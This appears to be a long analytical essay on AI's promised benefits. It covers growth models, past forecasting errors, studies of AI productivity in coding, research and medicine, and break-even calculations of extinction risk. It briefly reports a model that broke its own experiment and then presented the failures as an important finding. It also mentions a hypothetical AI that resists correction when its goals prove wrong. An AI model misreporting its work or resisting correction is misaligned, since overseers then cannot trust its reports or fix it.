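GDP measures what an economy produces for sale, plus government services, so it misses much of what AI's supporters promise. If a new drug gave a million retired people one more healthy year each, GDP would hardly change, but the benefit would be worth $100 billion at $100,000 per healthy year, a value health economists often use. GDP could even fall if a cheap cure replaced years of expensive treatment. A free AI tutor that replaces a paid one also lowers GDP, even if the child learns just as much. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home.

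GDP can also make AI look more useful than it is. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ends up needing it. And GDP doesn't count the distress of people who lose their jobs or the danger of a catastrophe.

Growth projections are therefore weak evidence about whether AI will lead to cures for disease. Anyone weighing AI's benefits has to estimate health gains separately, without counting them again as growth.

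### How far to trust the models

These models are useful for working out what a claim requires. In the Anthropic model, for example, AI would have to do about 30% of all work by 2030 for growth to reach 15% by then, so a reader can ask anyone who predicts that growth why firms would adopt AI so quickly. The models can't show that such growth will happen, because their users choose the most important inputs.

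Economists' long-range projections of growth from AI have almost no record of success. Nobody can fully check the ten-year estimates made in 2023 and 2024 until 2033 or 2034. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that predicting explosive growth means using economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. The same problem affects predictions that growth will stay slow even if machines can do nearly everything.

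The inputs are easier to check, because years before the effects show clearly in GDP, researchers can measure how many tasks AI does, how often firms use it and how much it saves. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that it would become clear over the next year or two how quickly these were rising. National statistics will take longer to distinguish the three Anthropic scenarios, which barely differ before 2028. Federal Reserve economists found only small effects on productivity by mid-2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026), which is what one would expect in any of the three.

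## Earlier forecasts about AI and what it has delivered so far

People have been making forecasts about AI since the 1950s, so many are now old enough to check. Researchers have also begun to measure how much AI helps the people who use it.

### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell. In a 1957 lecture based on their work, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 2026 they still aren't.

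Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. By 2025 American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI programs for radiology, yet hospitals were short of radiologists. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their results. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

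In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch for mistakes. Its rival Waymo had about 2,500 driverless cars at the end of that year. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found about 80% fewer crashes that caused injuries. The promised safety gain seems real, but Waymo accounts for very few of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

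Of the earlier forecasts, those for IBM's Watson most resembled today's promises about medicine. After Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began adapting it to advise cancer doctors. The centre spent about $62 million and shelved the project without using it to treat patients. Watson had answered quiz questions from tidy reference texts, but patients' records were full of gaps and abbreviations. The hospital also switched to a new records system partway through the project.

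### Capability forecasts that came too late

Since about 2020, by contrast, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI's best score on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The best score at the end of June 2022 was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

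A larger group made the same error in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who have an outstanding record at predicting world events, and experts in fields such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have come due. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to results that AI later achieved.

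| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raise all four results together, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. It is still a large error, especially for the superforecasters, whose average was 9.7%. On the full set of questions, individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is consistent with the older audits, in which trend forecasts did well.

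The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

### Slow on capabilities, fast on benefits

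These cases suggest that people have recently underestimated what AI will be able to do but overestimated how soon anyone will benefit from it. OpenAI describes the same gap in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), recalling that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and "not much about the world changed".

The pattern has exceptions. Simon's forecasts were about capabilities, and they were decades too early. Altman's expectation that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 was also about a capability, and it came true. Anthropic's sales beat its own target, although sales measure what customers will pay for AI rather than what they gain from it.

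Musk and IBM had products to sell and the tournament's forecasters did not, which may partly explain why the two groups made different errors. But disinterested people also overestimate benefits. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned whether 16 programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The tournament's forecasters were also too hopeful about carbon capture, which requires machinery that somebody has to pay for and build, even though they were too cautious about software.

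The pattern therefore seems real, but it comes from a handful of cases, and people remember the famous failures best. It doesn't show how much to correct a forecast. It does undermine a common argument for optimism, that experts keep underestimating AI and so probably underestimate its benefits too, because the experts' worst recent mistakes were about test scores rather than benefits.

### What programmers gain

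Programmers were among the first heavy users of AI, so there is more evidence about them than about any other workers. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured is out of date because AI tools have improved so much since early 2025. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, tried to repeat it with newer tools but concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. These programmers probably gain the most from AI, so the new trial would understate the benefit. Randomised trials are normally the best way to measure an effect, but they are hard to run once people depend on the tool.

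*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The number per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, ten months after the order. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

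AI didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI raised output by 46%. Their two more conservative methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly above zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. In code written before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

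The extra code roughly doubled the number of changes each reviewer had to handle. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but that figure wouldn't reflect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

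The company was also unusually keen on AI and placed no limit on spending, so its results are closer to the most a firm could have achieved than to the average. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even this company took until April 2026, 13 months later, to reach the point where it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as made with AI.

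A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), shows how much of the extra code reaches users. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

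| Measure of output | Output with AI ÷ output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A release is also only useful if people use it. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

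The three economists attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, half the value in the Anthropic growth scenarios. If the whole economy worked this way, making half of all work free would multiply output by about 2.5 instead of four. But software is only one industry, and the human steps can change, as they did at the firm that handed most of its code review to AI. The study measures today's bottleneck well but can't show whether it will still exist in 2036.

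### What researchers gain

The forecasts of cures depend more on faster research than on faster programming, and AI companies measure research gains among their own staff. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to give agents, which could explain part of the rise.

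The time a researcher saves is smaller than the success rate, because someone has to check the work. If a failed attempt is useless and the researcher then does the task by hand, the share of time saved is

success rate − (time to check ÷ time to do the task by hand).

Suppose a task takes three hours and checking takes 45 minutes, or 25% of that. The researcher would lose 2% of the three hours at March's success rate, break even at a 25% success rate, save 21% at October's rate, and save 65% at a 90% rate. Under these assumptions, an agent can improve for years without helping anyone and then become useful within months.

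Agents also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher's use of them came to $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

Finishing tasks is different from making discoveries. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure results at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the change. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI can speed up a whole field of research. But METR had no comparison group, and the field is AI itself, where researchers can test an idea on a computer in hours or days. Biologists who have to grow cells or follow patients can't get answers that quickly.

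AI also does worse when nobody has defined the task precisely. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing charts, and graded them as it would grade employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them set the limit on text length in an experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees, although the best averaged 82%.

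Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores, since a person has to find and fix the faults in work that is 65% right. They expect large effects once models pass the threshold on more tasks. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could do it acceptably, and its staff now partly automate that work. These tests come from one small organisation that does computer-based research, so they can't show how soon models will pass the threshold in a hospital or a laboratory.

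### What patients gain

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had finished human trials by the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, compared with the usual 47%. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with the usual 28%. If these higher rates lasted and success rates in later stages stayed the same, about one drug in six would reach the market instead of one in 15.

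That would be a large improvement, but ten drugs are too few to establish it. If AI-discovered drugs were no better than others, four or more out of ten would still pass Phase II about 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 115 completed Phase II trials to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 40% from one of 28%.

The most advanced drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule is probably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico took about 18 months to find a molecule ready for the final safety studies before human trials, which usually takes several years. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging,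 but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

Other results were mixed. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped a drug for a brain condition in 2025 after longer treatment failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025, Takeda reported that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase III trials. The drug's discoverers had relied heavily on computer simulations of molecules, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

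In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, using specialised programs to help supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised programs had already matched or exceeded that rate for some targets, so the advance was that a general-purpose model could do the work. A protein that binds its target is only a starting point for a drug, which must still be tested in animals and people.

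The strongest evidence that AI already benefits patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. In the AI group, radiologists had 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers. Results published in 2026 showed that the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers that appeared between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial began in 2021 with a specialised program, so this benefit did not depend on frontier AI. Hinton was partly right, since AI improved the reading of scans, but radiologists were still involved.

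### What the whole economy gains

American output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year after 2004. AI may have contributed, but the faster growth began before many firms were using AI seriously, and changes in the workforce after the pandemic could also explain it. National figures can easily miss a benefit that is large in only one industry. If software makes up 3% of an economy and AI raises its output by 30% over three years, the whole economy gains 0.3% a year, which ordinary revisions to the statistics could hide.

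In a survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80% of executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the previous three years, even though about 70% of the firms used it. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers with official records of pay and hours. Workers said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the economists found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

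The Danish data come from 2023 and 2024, and the executives mostly described years before capable agents existed, so neither study provides much evidence about the AI of late 2026. Executives may also fail to notice small gains. Low figures don't show whether large gains will come later, because we would expect them both early in a productivity J-curve and in an economy that will never gain much from AI.

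### From solved problems to benefits

AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model at the time scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test built to challenge professional mathematicians. Simon's forecast of an important new theorem has certainly come true by now, though possibly as much as 59 years late.

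These results make it much harder to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. They support the capability link in a benefit forecast and make Amodei's virtual biologist more plausible than it was in 2024. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof within hours, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones worked. Models can't learn in this way whether a drug prevents dementia, because no computer can yet check the answer.

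Several things have to happen before a theorem helps anyone. Other people have to check and understand it, and that work is growing. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them, and revised 14 others the same day. Someone then has to find a practical use for the theorem, which many theorems don't have, and the use has to work better than existing methods. A new algorithm, for example, may be faster only on problems far larger than anyone needs to solve. Finally, firms or hospitals have to build it into something they use. Some results can also do harm before they help, such as an advance in cryptography that weakens the codes protecting people's data.

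Compressed sensing moved from mathematics to medicine under favorable conditions. In 2006 the mathematicians Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao published proofs that one can often reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. This was obviously useful for MRI, because patients have to lie still while the scanner collects data. Researchers showed within about a year that the method worked for MRI, and scanner manufacturers already had hospitals as customers. American regulators cleared the first commercial scanners with the method in 2017, 11 years after the proofs. At that pace, a theorem proved in 2026 would reach patients in 2037.

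## How much risk a forecast benefit can justify

Forecasts of great benefits have often been wrong or decades early. They can still matter in a decision, because even a small chance of a very large gain can be worth some risk. The risk that worries people most is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and economists have calculated the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected gains of going ahead equal the expected losses. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%.

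### Bostrom's comparison

The highest figure comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who made his name by warning about existential risks, compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine would hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

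(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

A smaller benefit justifies less risk. If success gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because the people it saved would later die of something else. Three extra years would give a break-even risk of 7%. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI stopping ageing, a much bolder forecast than curing most diseases.

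Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because people also die without superintelligence, about 170,000 of them every day. But a surgeon can tell a patient how many earlier patients survived the operation and how long they lived afterwards. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, and the 1,400 years of life are an assumption about what success would bring.

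### Adding doubt about the long life

Humanity could survive the launch and still not get the 1,400 years. Bostrom's formula leaves this possibility out, but one can add it. Let p be the probability that the long life arrives, given no catastrophe, and suppose that people otherwise live their usual 40 years. The break-even risk becomes

1 − 40 ÷ (1,400p + 40(1 − p)).

The figures below come from this extension and are not Bostrom's own. The last column also discounts later years of life at 3% a year.

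| Chance of the long life, given no catastrophe | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 33% | 92% | 21% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |

Without discounting, doubt about the forecast makes surprisingly little difference to how much risk the formula justifies. By the formula, someone who gives the long life a 33% chance, the same as the earlier forecast with five links of 80% each, should still accept a 92% risk of killing everyone. Even someone who gives it one chance in a thousand should accept a 3% risk. These results are a reason to distrust the formula. Increasing the promised lifespan from 1,400 years to 14,000 would raise the 3% to 26% without any new evidence, so a forecaster could justify almost any gamble by promising more.

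Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, changes this. At 3% a year, the middle of the three rates Bostrom uses, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years are then worth only 1.8 times as much as the 40, and if the chance of getting them falls, the break-even risk falls almost in proportion. Many philosophers see no good reason to care less about a year just because it comes later. But people may value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Using his estimate of that effect instead of discounting lowers the 97% only to about 93%.

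### Why faster growth justifies little risk

AI companies also promise wealth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who later worked on the Anthropic growth scenarios, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk that wealth would justify. He found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they already are. If γ is 2, the gains shrink so quickly that wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones sets the scale so that a year of an average American's life is worth six times what that person consumes in a year, in line with the values economists use for safety policy. When γ is 2, the wellbeing of someone who consumes c times today's average is then

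7 − 1/c.

This gives 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that, and 7 at infinite consumption. Infinite consumption would therefore make life only a sixth better, and doubling today's consumption would achieve half of that gain.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use AI at all for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%.

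In his second model, the risk occurs only once, at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the break-even risk for different benefits, including a halved death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

| Benefit from AI | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
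| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1. With those values, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth hardly raises the risk worth taking, but halving the death rate raises it a lot. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and they are the same kind of good that a catastrophe would take away.

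So the dispute over whether AI will bring growth of 3% or 15% a year matters less here than the forecasts about health, which have a weaker record. Health forecasts scored below about 50% in Albright's audit, and most of Collins's dates for new treatments passed without the treatments arriving. Jones doesn't include a probability that people will live longer, but one can add it to his formula too. With γ at 2 and 10% growth taken as certain, a 50% chance of the lower death rate gives a break-even risk of 19%, and a 10% chance gives 8%.

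### One in a hundred thousand

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. "P(doom)" is AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In the paper's main case, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, γ is 2 and the discount rate is 3%. Even so, Growiec and Prettner find that society should develop such AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. If γ is 1 and the other inputs stay the same, that limit rises to 45%.

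Their answer is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, mostly because of where they set zero on the wellbeing scale. When γ is 2, they measure wellbeing as 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. Their published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, which already gives them 99.998% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed 47 times that level instead, the break-even risk would be about 1%, much closer to Jones's figure. Jones's scale is better grounded because it draws on how people trade money against small risks of death.

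Growiec and Prettner also leave out the benefit of longer life. They accept that including it would favour developing AI, but they think a badly aligned AI would create far more danger than AI could remove elsewhere. Their paper is therefore good evidence that wealth alone can't justify much risk for people who are already comfortable, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might stop ageing.

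Unlike Bostrom and Jones, they do consider the danger that AI might seem safe at first and cause extinction decades later. For example, an AI that runs the economy might resist correction when its goals turn out to be wrong. In that case, a successful launch would not show that the danger had passed.

### What to spend on safety

A break-even risk is the highest risk worth accepting when the only alternative is to go without the benefit. A patient who would accept a 29% chance of dying in surgery should still pay for a surgeon whose patients die only 5% of the time.

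Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much reducing that risk is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also notes that the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

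In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and enough spending could halve it. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he ran ten million simulations that varied them. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

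Nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research would remove, so these percentages can't be used to set a budget. But they don't depend on Amodei's forecast of cures, and they are based only on people alive now. People can support spending more on safety whether they expect great benefits from AI or none.

### People not yet born

Bostrom's comparison takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. It therefore leaves out the later generations that extinction would prevent from living. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticises this omission in *Full speed ahead!*, especially since Bostrom's earlier work helped to persuade many people that future generations matter. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges the omission, tells readers not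 to fixate on the numbers, and says he may never write the analysis that includes future generations.

Including future people can reverse the answer. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If each of them lived 73 years and counted as much as a person alive today, and if AI changed neither their number nor their lives, the justifiable risk would fall from 97% to about 0.0015%.

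But AI could change the lives of future generations. When Jones gives more weight to the future and AI brings only infinite wealth, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The 91% figure holds only if this AI is humanity's one chance at longer lives. If safer AI could provide them later, future generations would lose very little from the delay.

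Philosophers disagree about whether person-affecting views are defensible. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes what many regard as the most serious objection to them. Suppose parents can have either a child whose life will be barely good or a different child whose life will be wonderful. The first child isn't harmed by being born, so many person-affecting views permit the parents to choose that child. A growing number of philosophers accept this conclusion, and others have built versions of the view that avoid it. Thornley argues that these versions still face a dilemma.

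### Killing most people to help a few

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his formula can also stand for the share of people who die. A group of 1,000 people with 40 years left each has 40,000 years in all. If AI were certain to kill 970 of them and give the other 30 lives of 1,400 years each, the total would be 42,000 years. By the formula's standard this would be an improvement, though most people would call it monstrous.

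One reply is that the formula describes self-interest and doesn't show that killing is permissible. A person who doesn't know whether they will be among the 30 has the same life expectancy in both cases. Choosing to kill people also seems different from developing a technology that might kill them, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

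This is a fair defence of the formula's arithmetic, but it also limits what the formula can justify. If a higher average lifespan wouldn't justify the 970 deaths, it isn't a good enough reason for a government to impose the gamble on everyone. The gamble is arguably worse than the killing, since the 30 survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Jones makes the same simplification, treating the death of 10% of people as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people would disagree and might therefore want a lower limit on the risk.

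### Consent

In the surgery comparison, the patient agrees to the operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, instead compares AI developers to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers would refuse. AI's benefits are much larger than five minutes saved, but far more people are at risk, and AI developers, unlike the driver, have not asked them.

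Häggström doesn't think everyone has to agree. No large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, though without one, some people bear a risk they never accepted. He asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, and in his reply to Bostrom he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

One could reply, as Bostrom's paper suggests, that waiting also hurts people who haven't agreed to it. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, so a comfortable majority that votes for caution may be voting against those groups' interests. Jones's model has a similar implication, since extra consumption is worth more to the poor. That is a reason to ask these people what they want, but it doesn't entitle a company to assume they would agree to the gamble.

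Häggström guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people often answer such questions inconsistently. But Bostrom's inputs are also guesses about what people value.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% probability of extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases, so a limit only makes sense for the whole course of AI development.

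### Whether warnings are more reliable

Supporters of faster AI development can fairly object that forecasts of catastrophe are also unreliable. If a poor forecasting record is a reason to discount promised cures, it seems to be a reason to discount predicted disasters too.

Suppose the value of the future is 100 without AI and 141 with it, roughly the ratio in Jones's model with γ at 2, 10% growth and half the death rate. The break-even risk is 29%, so someone who believes warnings of a 10% risk should go ahead. If they then give the benefit only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the break-even risk falls to 3.9% and they should stop. But if they also cut the 10% risk to 1%, they should go ahead again. The answer can therefore depend on whether they discount only the promises or only the warnings.

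Some famous warnings failed badly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. The Washington Examiner's *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century*, an opinion piece, lists mistakes like this alongside 1970s newspaper stories about a coming ice age. But its examples were chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often warnings fail.

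Other collections suggest that people more often ignored sound warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes cases such as lead in petrol, tobacco smoke, mercury and the pesticide DDT. Most of its cases are dangers that governments failed to act on despite early evidence. This collection is selective too, because its editors wanted lessons from neglected warnings. The agency acknowledged that its first report, in 2001, had neglected false alarms, and it added a study of them. According to The Nature Institute, the researchers examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged only four to be clear examples of unnecessary regulation, including the American rush to vaccinate against swine flu in 1976. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it.

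Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, chose a fairer sample of 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoride in water to contraceptive pills. With decades of hindsight, he looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases they had. Similar questions apply to AI, where a warning from someone who sells safety services deserves more suspicion than one from a researcher who loses money by giving it.

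Warnings are harder to score than promises for two reasons. First, a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. In 1974, chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase them out, which prevented the worst damage. Second, nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, so every such forecast whose date has passed must have been wrong. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the next forecast will be wrong, and people who think extinction is likely can't have past successes to show.

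### How far the experts disagree

Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for experts in the relevant fields. Jones reports that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They report that Altman, Amodei and Musk have given estimates of about 10% to 25%.

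Some of these people gave the chance of extinction by 2100, while others assumed that superintelligence arrives or included disasters short of extinction. But these differences can't explain a gap between estimates of 0.4% and nearly 100%.

No group is clearly the most reliable. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so they may also underestimate how powerful it will become, though they could still be right that people would keep control of it. The experts know more about AI, but people who study a danger professionally were probably more worried about it than others to begin with. Newspapers also tend to repeat the most frightening estimates, just as investors and ministers tend to repeat the most exciting promises.

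Disagreement of this kind doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who thinks 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50% are equally likely to be right should use their average, about 16%. The 50% estimate accounts for most of that average, so the decision depends heavily on how much weight they give the most worried experts. Similarly, a small chance of a 1,400-year life accounts for most of the expected benefit.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

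People who hold back AI that would have been safe can usually launch it later, but they can't correct the mistake of launching AI that causes extinction. This is the best reason to treat the two errors differently, and it applies even if forecasts of benefits and forecasts of extinction are equally unreliable.

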